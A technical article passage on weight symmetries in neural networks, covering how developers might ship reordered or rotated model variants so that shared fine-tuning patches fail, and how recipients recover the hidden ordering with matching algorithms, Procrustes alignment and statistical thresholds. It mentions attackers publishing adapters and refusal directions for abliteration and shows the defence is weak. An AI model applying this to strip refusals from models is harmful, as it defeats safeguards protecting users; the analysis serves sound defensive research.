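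A recipient who doesn't know $P$ can't arrange such a match, but doesn't need to. If the entries of $A$ are independent draws from one distribution, every order is equally likely, so the recipient's results will be as good on average as on the original. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) states this condition for networks trained on reordered data, using the same step-by-step induction. For rotated data, it requires the random starting values to follow a Gaussian distribution, which rotation doesn't change.

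### The same result for transformers

The proof above works for any network with the symmetry. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, also worked it out layer by layer for transformers, for a reordering of the residual stream. Let each row of $Z$ be one token's vector, so that reordering the coordinates turns $Z$ into $ZP$. A layer that computes $Z_{i}=Z_{i-1}W^\top$ has the gradient

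$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_i}\right)^{\!\top} Z_{i-1}.$$

Reordering the coordinates on both sides of the layer puts a $P$ after each of the two factors, which changes the gradient to $P^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}P$. The weights of the reordered layer are $P^\top WP$, so the gradient changes in the same way as the weights. The proof also covers the normalisation scales, the constants and the feed-forward matrices. It requires the two runs to start from matching weights, but according to the paper, someone training from scratch can ignore this because the starting weights are random.

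They checked the result by fine-tuning three pretrained models in both the normal and the permuted order. An image model scored 97.75 percent on CIFAR-10 in the normal order and 97.94 percent in the permuted one. On film reviews, BERT scored 94.00 and 93.72 percent, and GPT-2 94.03 and 93.66. They attribute the small gaps to randomness in training. *Hufu* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, uses the result for a watermarking system later renamed TokenMark. One of its theorems states that the forward computation is the same after reordering, and another that the gradients correspond. The paper combines the two recursively to cover a whole training run.

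### Adam and rotation

Most people fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that gives every weight its own step size. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

Adam applies the same formula, with the same constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$, to each weight separately, so reordering the weights only reorders the results. The full version also corrects both averages in the early steps, equally for all weights. Flipping the sign of a weight's gradients flips the sign of $m$ but leaves $v$ unchanged, because $v$ uses squared gradients, so the update only changes sign. The induction therefore works for Adam as well, provided $m$ and $v$ start at zero.

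Adam, however, can separate rotated copies on its first step, when it moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size. If two weights have the gradient (3, 4), Adam takes the step $-\eta(1,1)$. A rotation that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) turns that step into $-\eta(1.4,-0.2)$. But given the gradient (5, 0), Adam takes the step $-\eta(1,0)$, so the second copy is no longer the rotated version of the first.

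*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls, 2026) proves that reorderings with sign flips are the only orthogonal changes that always commute with Adam. These are also the changes that a Llama-style model normally allows to its residual stream if the developer hasn't absorbed the normalisation scales. A developer who wants to affect training with an orthogonal change therefore has to either absorb the scales and rotate the stream, or rotate the coordinates inside the attention heads.

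Ordinary gradient descent commutes with rotation, since the proof needs only an orthogonal matrix. But if the residual stream is rotated, training must keep the normalisation scales fixed at 1, or the rotation stops being a symmetry. Adapters usually leave these scales unchanged, but full fine-tuning normally changes them. Rescaling isn't orthogonal, so it can alter even ordinary gradient descent.

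Rotated copies can end up quite different after training with Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function but had differently rotated query and key matrices. At the first step, Adam separated them about 10,000 times as far as it separated copies that differed by tiny random noise. By the end of training, the relative difference between the products of their query and key matrices was 56 percent. Gradient descent kept the pairs together, apart from numerical noise. These results don't show that rotation would obstruct an attacker, because a different result isn't necessarily worse.

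In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) measured how much rotation slows training. They computed gradients normally but ran Adam in a randomly rotated basis. When they rotated all the parameters together, training took 16 percent longer for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 96 percent longer for a small image transformer. ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, hardly slowed. The rotated gradients were more alike in size, so Adam had less variation to adapt to.

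These figures probably overstate what a developer could achieve, because mixing all the parameters isn't a symmetry of the network. A rotation of the residual stream mixes fewer weights at a time. In the matrices that read from the stream, it mixes only the weights leading into the same neuron, and Maes and colleagues found no significant slowdown from this. In the matrices that write to the stream, it mixes only the weights coming out of the same neuron, which slowed training, but less than mixing whole layers did. They also found a basis, calculated from the gradients, in which Adam trained GPT-2 faster than in the usual one.

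Their models were trained from scratch, so the effect on fine-tuning could be different, but a 16 percent slowdown would add only about half an hour to a three-hour fine-tuning run. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that rotating the data can also strongly affect how well a model trained with Adam handles new examples.

A recipient could also avoid the problem by choosing another optimiser. Gradient descent with momentum commutes with rotation, and so does Muon, which adjusts its steps for a whole matrix at once. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a version of Muon trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. The paper also discusses a mismatch that can arise from using Muon on a model pretrained with Adam, so switching may have a drawback.

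### What happens to a patch

If training on the original produces the patch $\tau=\theta_T-\theta_0$, matching training on the variant produces $P\theta_T-P\theta_0=P\tau$. Adding $\tau$ to the variant without permuting it first applies the updates to the wrong weights.

In the three-neuron example, one training step produced the patch (0.2, 0.3, 0). Adding it directly to the variant's outgoing weights, (5, 2, −1), gives (5.2, 2.3, −1). Adding the reordered patch, (0, 0.2, 0.3), gives (5, 2.2, −0.7). The table compares the outputs for the training input and for another input that the patch should barely affect.

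| Model | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy, no patch | 2 | 22 |
| Original with its patch | 4.6 | 22.2 |
| Variant with the original's patch | 3.2 | 23.1 |
| Variant with the reordered patch | 4.6 | 22.2 |

The misplaced patch achieves less than half of the intended change and has over five times the side effect. In a real layer, much less of the patch would land on the right neurons by chance, since a random order of 14,336 neurons keeps only one of them in place on average. A misplaced patch would then act much like random noise of the same size, so it might do almost nothing if it is small but could damage the model if it is large.

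A patch fails only if it touches weights that the developer has changed. Many adapters modify just the attention matrices, and these would work perfectly on a variant with only its feed-forward neurons reordered. An attacker could also publish a residual-stream direction associated with refusals, for recipients to remove with abliteration. The same direction would work on every variant that keeps the original residual-stream coordinates. To interfere with both kinds of attack, the developer also has to change the attention heads and the residual stream.

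Symmetry variants don't stop people from sharing a prompt or a complete modified model. A training recipe also carries over fully under reordering and sign flips, so each recipient can run it to get the correct patch for their own copy without anyone having to find $P$. Under rotation, a recipe that uses Adam may work somewhat differently, but abliteration is unaffected because the direction it finds rotates with the stream. The variants block only patches tied to particular weights, and only until someone works out $P$ by comparing the two copies.

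## Proofs and algorithms for recovering the hidden reordering

Anyone with a variant and a reference model can try to recover the hidden reordering from the weights alone. For one layer, this is a linear assignment problem, which means pairing two equal-sized sets one to one to maximize total similarity. Computers can solve it exactly, even for thousands of neurons. A whole network is harder in theory because each layer's order affects how the next layer compares, but exact variants avoid this difficulty.

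### Matching one layer

Write each neuron as a row of numbers, made up of its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weights. Let $X$ hold the reference's rows and $Y$ the variant's. The recipient wants a permutation $S$ that puts the variant's rows back in the reference's order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, look for the permutation that makes the two sets of weights as close as possible. The squared distance between them is

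$$\|X-SY\|^2=\|X\|^2+\|Y\|^2-2\,\langle X,SY\rangle,$$

where the last term multiplies the corresponding entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. Reordering rows doesn't change the first two terms, so the distance is smallest when the paired rows have the largest total dot product. The recipient therefore needs only a table of the dot products between every reference neuron and every variant neuron.

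The three neurons in the earlier example have the rows (1, 2, 0, 2), (3, −1, 1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1, 5). The variant has the third neuron at the front, which gives this table:

| | Variant neuron 1 | Variant neuron 2 | Variant neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference neuron 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Reference neuron 2 | −11 | −1 | 12 |
| Reference neuron 3 | 31 | 10 | −11 |

Choosing the largest number in each row would pair reference neurons 1 and 3 with the same variant neuron, neuron 1, whose large weights inflate its dot products. Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, the correct one has the highest total, 9 + 12 + 31 = 52, and the next best has 32.

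The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one. It first turns similarities into costs by subtracting each entry from the largest in its row. The rows become (0, 1, 11), (23, 13, 0) and (0, 21, 42). It then subtracts each column's smallest cost from every entry in that column. Only the middle column changes here, leaving (0, 0, 11), (23, 12, 0) and (0, 20, 42). Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so this step lowers every pairing's total cost by the same amount and can't change which is best. The recipient can pair reference neuron 1 with variant neuron 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, all at zero cost. No cost is negative, so no pairing can beat this one.

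If the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm covers them with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. It subtracts the smallest uncovered cost from all the uncovered entries, adds it to the entries where two lines cross, and tries again. The running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 3 trillion steps, or 50 minutes at a billion steps per second.

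*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead fills the table with cosine similarities, dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two rows. In the example, each neuron has a similarity of exactly 1 with its true partner, while neurons 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.60.

### Matching all the layers

In a deep network, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so two unknown reorderings affect the same matrix. Let $W_1,\dots,W_L$ be the weight matrices, with $A$ marking the reference and $B$ the variant. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the permutations $S_1,\dots,S_{L-1}$ that maximise

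$$\langle W_1^A,S_1W_1^B\rangle+\langle W_2^A,S_2W_2^BS_1^\top\rangle+\dots+\langle W_L^A,W_L^BS_{L-1}^\top\rangle.$$

The columns of the first matrix and the rows of the last have known labels, such as image pixels and output classes. In the matrices between them, the order of both the rows and the columns is unknown.

If every permutation except $S_\ell$ is held fixed, only two terms depend on $S_\ell$, and finding the best $S_\ell$ is again a linear assignment problem. Its table is

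$$W_\ell^A\,S_{\ell-1}\,(W_\ell^B)^\top+(W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top S_{\ell+1}\,W_{\ell+1}^B.$$

The first part compares the neurons' incoming weights and the second part compares their outgoing weights, both using the current guesses for the neighbouring layers. The algorithm starts with every layer in its existing order. It visits the layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for each, and repeats until a full pass changes nothing.

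Each change increases the total similarity, so the algorithm never repeats a combination of orders. Since there are finitely many combinations, it must eventually stop. It may stop at a combination that isn't the best overall, if improving it would require changing two layers at once. On one graphics card, it took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50.

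Ainsworth and colleagues use a small example to show why the algorithm uses outgoing as well as incoming weights. Two networks have the same two first-layer weights, 1 and a number just above 1, and both return roughly their input. One passes the signal through its first neuron and the other through its second. Matching the neurons by their first-layer weights alone leaves them in place, and averaging the two networks then gives one that returns about half its input. Matching them by the later layers as well swaps the neurons, and the averaged network then returns roughly its input.

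#### Why the general problem is hard

Ainsworth and colleagues proved that weight matching is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices. A fast algorithm for every case would therefore also give fast algorithms for many other problems, for which researchers have found none despite decades of work.

Their proof uses the quadratic assignment problem, which is known to be NP-hard. An example is placing factories on sites to minimize the cost of shipping goods between them. The cost of putting a factory on a site depends on where the other factories go, so there is no fixed table of costs to give the Hungarian algorithm. In matrix form, the problem is to apply the same reordering to the rows and columns of a matrix $C$ so that it best fits a matrix $D$.

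Matching a middle layer allows different orders for the rows and columns. To rule this out, the proof adds a large multiple of the identity matrix to $C$ and subtracts the same multiple from $D$. Any solution with different row and column orders then scores worse than every solution with a single order. So a program that could always match such layers quickly could also solve the factory problem quickly.

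NP-hardness only means that some cases are hard. Reordering a trained network produces a much easier case, so a developer can't rely on NP-hardness to make a secure variant.

### Why exact variants are easy

The recipient of an exact variant can recover the reordering layer by layer, starting from the input. The inputs have known labels, so each first-layer neuron in the variant has exactly the same incoming weights as its partner in the reference. After pairing these neurons, the recipient can put the columns of the second matrix back in order. The second-layer neurons can then be paired in the same way, and so on through the network.

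At each layer, the recipient can sort both lists of neurons by their first weight, breaking ties with the second weight, then the third, and so on, and pair the neurons that end up in the same position. A lookup table works just as well. *Find the Lady* (2023) matches each neuron to the one with the highest cosine similarity, which also works when the copies differ slightly. Git Re-Basin's algorithm isn't necessary here, but in a handful of tests by Ainsworth and colleagues, it recovered a random reordering exactly in three or four passes over the layers.

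If the residual stream keeps its original coordinates, the recipient can match each feed-forward layer separately and in any order, because every layer reads from the same stream.

A developer could make this harder by also reordering the stream, which scrambles the weights inside every neuron's row. But the embedding table has one row per token, and the recipient has to know which row belongs to which token to use the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, each coordinate of the stream is a column of 128,256 entries in this table, one per token. The recipient can therefore match these columns between the two copies, comparing absolute similarities if the developer may have flipped signs. The recovered order then applies to every other matrix in the model.

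### Recovering rotations and scales

The embedding table also reveals a rotation of the residual stream. In the earlier example, a rotation turned (3, 4) into (5, 0). Suppose these are the vectors of one token in the two copies, and another token has (1, 0) in the reference and (0.6, −0.8) in the variant. The second token gives the first column of the rotation matrix directly. The first token then gives the other column, because three times the first column plus four times the second must equal (5, 0). The matrix is

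$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two tokens are enough in two dimensions, and 4,096 tokens with independent vectors are enough in 4,096 dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 31 times as many tokens as it needs, so the recipient can average out rounding errors and other small differences. If $E$ is the reference's embedding table and $E'$ the variant's, the best estimate is the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises

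$$\|E'-EQ^\top\|^2.$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. To solve it, the recipient computes $E'^\top E$ and factors it as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ only scales the axes. Dropping $\Sigma$ gives $Q=UV^\top$. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) uses this method to test whether one language model derives from another. If the two models have different vocabularies, it uses only the tokens they share.

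Zhang and Goldstein then check whether the estimate of $Q$ is close to a plain reordering. They use an assignment algorithm to find the best permutation and add up the entries of the estimate that it selects. For an exact reordering of 4,096 coordinates, the total is 4,096. Their formula implies that a total above roughly 245 is extremely unlikely for unrelated models, so a recipient can tell whether they have a suitable reference.

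Rescaling is easier to undo. If a neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) in the reference and (10, 20) in the variant, the two rows still have a cosine similarity of 1, and the ratio of their lengths gives the factor of 10. In a SwiGLU block, the recipient can match neurons by their gate rows, which the developer can't rescale, and then compare the up rows to find each factor and its sign. The recipient handles altered normalisation scales by multiplying each copy's scales into the next matrix before comparing anything.

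The developer can change the value matrices in the attention heads in more complicated ways, by multiplying each one by any invertible matrix $B$. Zhang and Goldstein's method looks for orthogonal changes, and they say it may fail to recover a general $B$. They leave that problem, and some combinations of changes, to future work. For an exact variant, however, ordinary least squares is enough. After the recipient has undone the rotation of the stream, $W_v'=BW_v$ gives 524,288 equations for the 16,384 entries of $B$ in a Llama head. The recipient can try each of the layer's eight value heads as a partner, and only the right one will fit without error. The same approach works for the query and key matrices.

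A recipient can also check the feed-forward matching without knowing the true order. A neuron's gate and up rows always move together, so Zhu and colleagues match the gate rows and the up rows separately and test whether the two recovered orders agree. Two unrelated orders would agree on almost no neurons, so widespread agreement is strong evidence that the match is right.

### Aligning copies without the original

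Two recipients can also align their copies with each other. If one has $P_1\theta$ and the other has $P_2\theta$, matching the two copies gives $P_2P_1^\top$, which converts any patch made for the first copy into one for the second. Neither recipient needs to know $\theta$, $P_1$ or $P_2$. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' test works on two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor and doesn't need the ancestor.

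Recipients can also chain alignments. If 1,000 recipients have different variants, they can pick one copy as a standard, match the other 999 to it, and publish every patch for the standard copy, without comparing all 499,500 pairs.

Recipients could even align their copies without seeing each other's, if they agreed on a canonical order. For example, everyone could sort the neurons in each layer by the length of their gate rows, after multiplying in the normalisation scales. Reordering the neurons or rotating the residual stream doesn't change these lengths, so every variant would end up in the same order. For the stream itself, everyone could use the axes $V$ from the singular value decomposition $E=U\Sigma V^\top$ of their own embedding table, ordered by singular value, with a rule to fix the signs. They could also scale every up row to length 1. People would then publish patches for this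 standard form.

Researchers already identify related models using quantities that don't change when neurons are reordered. *SELF* (2025) makes a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), shuffling the feed-forward neurons of four fine-tuned public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters removed more than 93 percent of their direct weight similarity to their base models, but changed the paper's order-independent score by less than 0.0000001. Such a score shows that two copies are related but not which neurons correspond, so converting a patch from one copy to the other still requires sorting or matching the neurons.

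Sorting by length is fragile if the copies aren't exact. If the lengths in a layer of 14,336 neurons spread over a range of 10 percent, neighbours in the sorted list differ by less than 0.001 percent on average, so even light fine-tuning could reorder many of them. Matching whole rows is much more robust because it uses thousands of weights per neuron. As a compromise, if the stream is already in a standard form, a patch's publisher could include 20 weights from each neuron as a label. At 16 bits per weight, the labels for all the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 18 megabytes.

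### How much noise would hide the order

A developer could add random noise to each copy after reordering it, so that no neuron is identical to one in another copy. The copies would no longer compute exactly the same function, but small differences might be acceptable. The developer would need to know how much noise makes matching impossible.

Statisticians study this question as database alignment. Two databases describe the same $n$ people with $d$ numbers each, but one has no names, and the numbers in it are only correlated with those in the other. An attacker wants to work out which records belong to the same person. For a neural network, the people are neurons and the numbers are their weights. Dai, Cullina and Kiyavash (2019), in *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features*, found how strong the correlation $\rho$ must be to recover the whole order when the numbers follow a Gaussian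 distribution. The threshold is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{4\log n}{d},$$

with natural logarithms. For large $n$, the most likely pairing is almost certainly right above this threshold, and no method can reliably recover the whole order below it. The Hungarian algorithm finds the most likely pairing, so the recipient doesn't need an impractical search to reach the limit.

The formula comes from the simplest mistake, swapping two neurons. Dai and colleagues show that the chance of a particular swap looking at least as good as the true ordering is at most $(1-\rho^2)^{d/2}$. There are about $n^2/2$ possible swaps, so mistakes become unlikely once $n^2(1-\rho^2)^{d/2}$ is well below 1. Taking logarithms gives the threshold.

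For one matrix in a Llama 3.1 8B feed-forward layer, $n$ is 14,336 and $d$ is 4,096. The right-hand side is then 4 × 9.57 / 4,096, or about 0.0093, which makes $\rho$ about 0.10. K and Nazer (2022), in *Detecting Correlated Gaussian Databases*, write such a correlation as a signal plus independent noise, with the noise $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ times the size of the signal. That ratio is about 10.3 here, so the developer would have to add noise roughly ten times as large as the weights to bring $\rho$ down to 0.10.

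Hiding most of the order takes even more noise. Ahmad Yarandi and Ganassali (2026), in *Sharp Statistical Thresholds for Attributed Gaussian Graph Matching*, show that almost all the matches can be recovered with as little as about half the signal strength needed to recover all of them. Below that point, no method can recover any fixed fraction of the matches. The table applies these results to the Llama layer, as well as an upper bound on the error probability that K and Nazer restate from Dai and colleagues.

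| Noise relative to weights | Correlation | Recovery of the neuron order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | Chance of any error below $10^{-300}$ |
| 8 | 0.12 | Chance of any error at most 0.2% |
| 10.3 | 0.10 | Threshold for recovering the whole order |
| 14.6 | 0.07 | Threshold for recovering almost all of it |

Zhang and Goldstein found that adding noise to just the embedding table, at the same scale as its weights, reduced two models to near-random guessing on a knowledge test. A developer who added noise to hide the order of a model's neurons would therefore make the model useless long before the order was hidden.

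These calculations use only one of the three matrices. If the noise is equally strong in all three, a recipient who uses all 12,288 of a neuron's weights could recover the whole order with noise up to about 18 times as large as the weights.

#### Where real weights differ from the theory

The theorem assumes that the entries in each row are independent and Gaussian, that the rows are independent, and that $n$ is large. The last assumption matters least because the error limit in the table applies to any $n$ and $d$.

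The weights of a real neuron aren't independent, which reduces the information they provide. Dai and colleagues allow for correlated numbers by switching to independent coordinates and adding up the information from each. If a neuron's 4,096 weights varied in only 400 independent directions, the correlation at the threshold would be 0.30, and noise would have to be about 3.2 times the size of the weights to hide the order. That is still far more noise than a model is likely to tolerate.

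Some neurons may also be nearly identical, so a little noise could make them impossible to tell apart. This would hardly help the developer, because a patch has almost the same effect on either of two neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are almost the same. Noise can also make neurons with very small weights hard to identify, but they usually contribute little to the output.

The theorem doesn't cover later training, which changes the weights in a more structured way than random noise does, but there is reason to expect that training leaves the alignment largely intact. Zhang and Goldstein point out that rotating the residual stream doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Plain gradient descent with very small steps therefore doesn't tend to rotate the stream. Adam doesn't follow the gradient exactly, but they expect it to behave similarly. Neurons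 also seem to keep their places. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) reports that matching the weights of language models fine-tuned from the same starting point left every neuron where it was. If a developer fine-tunes a model and then shuffles it, the shuffle is probably the only reordering that a recipient has to undo.

All of this assumes that a true pairing exists. Two networks trained from different random starting weights have no shared original order, and a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other. An assignment algorithm will still return the best pairing it can find, even if that pairing is too poor to transfer a patch.

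## Experiments on aligning networks that were trained separately

Aligning two separately trained networks is much harder than undoing a developer's reordering of weights, because the networks can distribute the same computation differently across their neurons.

Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny networks that no reordering of neurons can align. Both correctly classify every point by whether it has a negative first coordinate and a positive second coordinate. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, while the other checks them in the opposite order. Each has two hidden layers of two neurons, so there are only four ways to pair the neurons, and blending the two networks' weights causes errors under all four.

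Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand, and they think ordinary training tends to avoid such pairs. A developer could, in principle, train several copies separately instead of shuffling one model's weights, so it matters how well separately trained networks align in practice.

### The loss barrier

To test whether two networks line up, researchers usually blend their weights. If the networks have weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, each blend is $(1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the amount by which the worst blend's loss exceeds the average loss of the two original networks:

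$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

If the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, meaning that every network on the straight line between them in weight space performs about as well as they do.

Two copies that compute the same function can have a high barrier between them. In the earlier example, the three-neuron network and its reordered variant both output 2 for the input (2, 1). Averaging their weights position by position gives a network that outputs 10. If 2 is the desired output and the loss is half the squared error, both copies have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 32. Putting the variant's neurons back in order makes the two copies identical, so the barrier disappears. With separately trained networks, some of the barrier may remain even after the best matching.

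### Git Re-Basin's experiments

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which learns from small random batches of examples, have no barrier between them once their neurons are in a suitable order. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in 2022 with three methods for finding that order. The first compares weights, using the layer-by-layer algorithm from the previous section. The second compares the neurons' activity on the training data. The third, which is the slowest, trains the order itself to reduce the loss of the averaged network.

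All three methods removed the barrier between networks with three layers of 512 neurons that recognise handwritten digits. Ainsworth and colleagues also matched five such networks and averaged their weights. The averaged network had a loss of 0.073 on new digits, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the individual networks, but it was slightly less accurate, at 98.3 percent compared with about 98.6.

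At normal width, two ResNet20 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs still had a barrier between them after matching. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider and eventually reached zero, which nobody had achieved before with separately trained ResNets. Matching two networks 32 times as wide as normal took 194 seconds.

ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder. Matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67 percent. The averaged network had 51 percent accuracy, compared with about 76 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. An older matching method that goes through the layers only once produced an average with 1.4 percent accuracy. Git Re-Basin's algorithm reached about 7 percent when Ainsworth and colleagues stopped it after one pass, so it needed repeated passes to work well.

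Ainsworth and colleagues also list cases in which matching failed, including narrow networks, networks early in their training, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) trained on handwritten digits, and digit networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate. It also failed on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that has few reorderings available. A failed search doesn't prove that no good order exists, because there are far too many orders to try them all. But they suspected that separately trained networks also differ in ways that reordering can't undo.

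### Transformers need rotations as well

Experiments on transformers seem to support this. Theus and colleagues trained pairs of small vision transformers and a pair of small GPT-2 language models. All had six layers, with a residual stream of 256 numbers in the vision transformers and 512 in the language models. The models in each pair had the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

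Theus and colleagues' weight matching reorders the feed-forward neurons and attention heads and rotates the residual stream. It compares heads by the product of their query and key matrices and the product of their value and output matrices, since these products don't depend on the basis inside the head. Learned matching starts from this result and trains the alignment to reduce the blended model's loss. They also tried a restricted version that could reorder the stream but not rotate it. The table gives the loss barriers.

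| Matching method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Neuron activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weights, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a barrier of 4.35 means the worst blend has about 77 times the perplexity of the original models, while a barrier of 0.41 means about 1.5 times. The GPT-2 models thus came close to linear mode connectivity but didn't reach it.

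Learned matching needs training data and some computing power. For the vision transformers, it took five passes through the data, compared with 150 to train each model. When it started from the weight matching, the barrier vanished within one or two passes, but without that start a barrier remained after 15. The extra training mainly adjusted the rotation and hardly changed which neurons and heads were paired. In these small models, the weights alone seem to have been enough to find the pairs, and the rotation was the harder part. Theus and colleagues had too little computing power to try larger language models.

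### Carrying a patch to another pretrained model

A low barrier means that the average of two models performs about as well as the originals, but it doesn't guarantee that a patch made for one model will have the same effect on a new one. Researchers have studied patch transfer because companies keep releasing new versions of their models, and users would rather not repeat their fine-tuning each time.

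Most of the experiments use CLIP, a family of image models that can classify pictures without task-specific training by comparing them with written labels. The researchers fine-tune one CLIP model on a task, such as reading house numbers, and convert the task vector for a second CLIP model trained on different data. A useful measure is the share of the fine-tuning gain that the converted vector recovers. If the second model scores 60 percent without the vector, 75 percent with it and 90 percent after its own fine-tuning, the vector recovers half the gain.

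#### Reordering the patch

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) converted patches by reordering alone, without data. Their method, TransFusion, keeps coordinates from different attention heads separate, because mixing them would change the model's outputs. It first pairs whole heads by their singular values, which don't depend on coordinate order, and then matches the coordinates within each pair.

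Adding the unconverted patches reduced the second model's accuracy by 22.0 percentage points on house numbers and 7.6 points on satellite photographs. Adding patches converted with TransFusion raised accuracy on those tasks by 3.6 and 5.0 points, but by only 1.1 points on traffic signs and 0.2 on textures. Converting the patches with Git Re-Basin's algorithm raised accuracy by less than one point on every task except textures, where accuracy fell slightly.

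These are small gains for tasks on which fine-tuning often adds 40 points or more. Later papers tested TransFusion on other pairs of CLIP models and compared it with full fine-tuning. It recovered only about 1 to 5 percent of the average gain from fine-tuning.

#### Filtering the patch with labelled examples

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, which transfers a patch without matching neurons. GradFix uses a few labelled examples to calculate whether each weight in the second model should go up or down to reduce the loss. For each weight, it finds the direction that reduces the loss for most of the examples, and deletes the patch's change if it goes the other way. If the patch is (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and most examples call for increasing each of the three weights, GradFix adds (0.4, 0, 0.2).

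With one labelled image per class, GradFix recovered 25 percent of the fine-tuning gain on average over five tasks, compared with 14 percent for brief fine-tuning on the same images. With five images per class, GradFix recovered 33 percent and brief fine-tuning 26 percent. On five language tasks, with 50 labelled examples per class, GradFix recovered about a third of the gain between two versions of the language model T5.

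It isn't clear how much of this came from the patch. One test reversed every part of the patch that disagreed with the vote, instead of deleting it, so the examples determined the direction of every change and the patch only its size. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 64.18 percent with reversal and 64.45 percent with deletion. GradFix therefore seems closer to a single step of training on the new model than to a conversion of the old patch.

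#### Matching activity and gradients

Two methods from 2026 rotate the patch instead of reordering or filtering it. THESEUS, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, runs the same examples through both models and records each layer's inputs and outputs. It then solves a Procrustes problem to find the rotation $R_{\text{in}}$ that best maps the first model's inputs to the second's, and another to find $R_{\text{out}}$ for the outputs. The converted patch is

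$$\tau_B=R_{\text{out}}\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

If the second model were an exact variant with reordered neurons or a rotated stream, then with enough examples these matrices would equal the developer's own changes, and the conversion would be exact. Between two CLIP models with the same design but different pretraining, THESEUS recovered 35 percent of the fine-tuning gain with one image per class and 47 percent with 20. The matrices needn't be square, so the method also works between models of different widths, where it recovered 34 percent of the gain with 1,600 images.

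The conversion itself doesn't need labels. The experiments used a labelled validation set to choose how strongly to apply each patch, but accuracy stayed fairly steady over a wide range of strengths.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, argue that matching a layer's outputs is the wrong target. Under ordinary gradient descent, each training step changes a weight matrix by

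$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,x^\top,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A task vector is the sum of many such products. Their method, BiCo, therefore matches the two models' inputs and output gradients. Calculating the gradients requires labelled examples, but BiCo doesn't tune the patch's strength.

Between CLIP models of the same design, BiCo recovered 43 percent of the gain with one labelled image per class and 58 percent with five. Between models of different widths, it recovered 12 percent with ten images in total and 54 percent with 100. The results for language models were more modest. Son and colleagues transferred patches from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a simple classifier on top of the model with 200 examples. Average accuracy on five language tasks was 71.1 percent with the unchanged model and 76.1 percent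 with the patched one, while full fine-tuning reached 86.8 percent.

#### Rebuilding the patch from its effects

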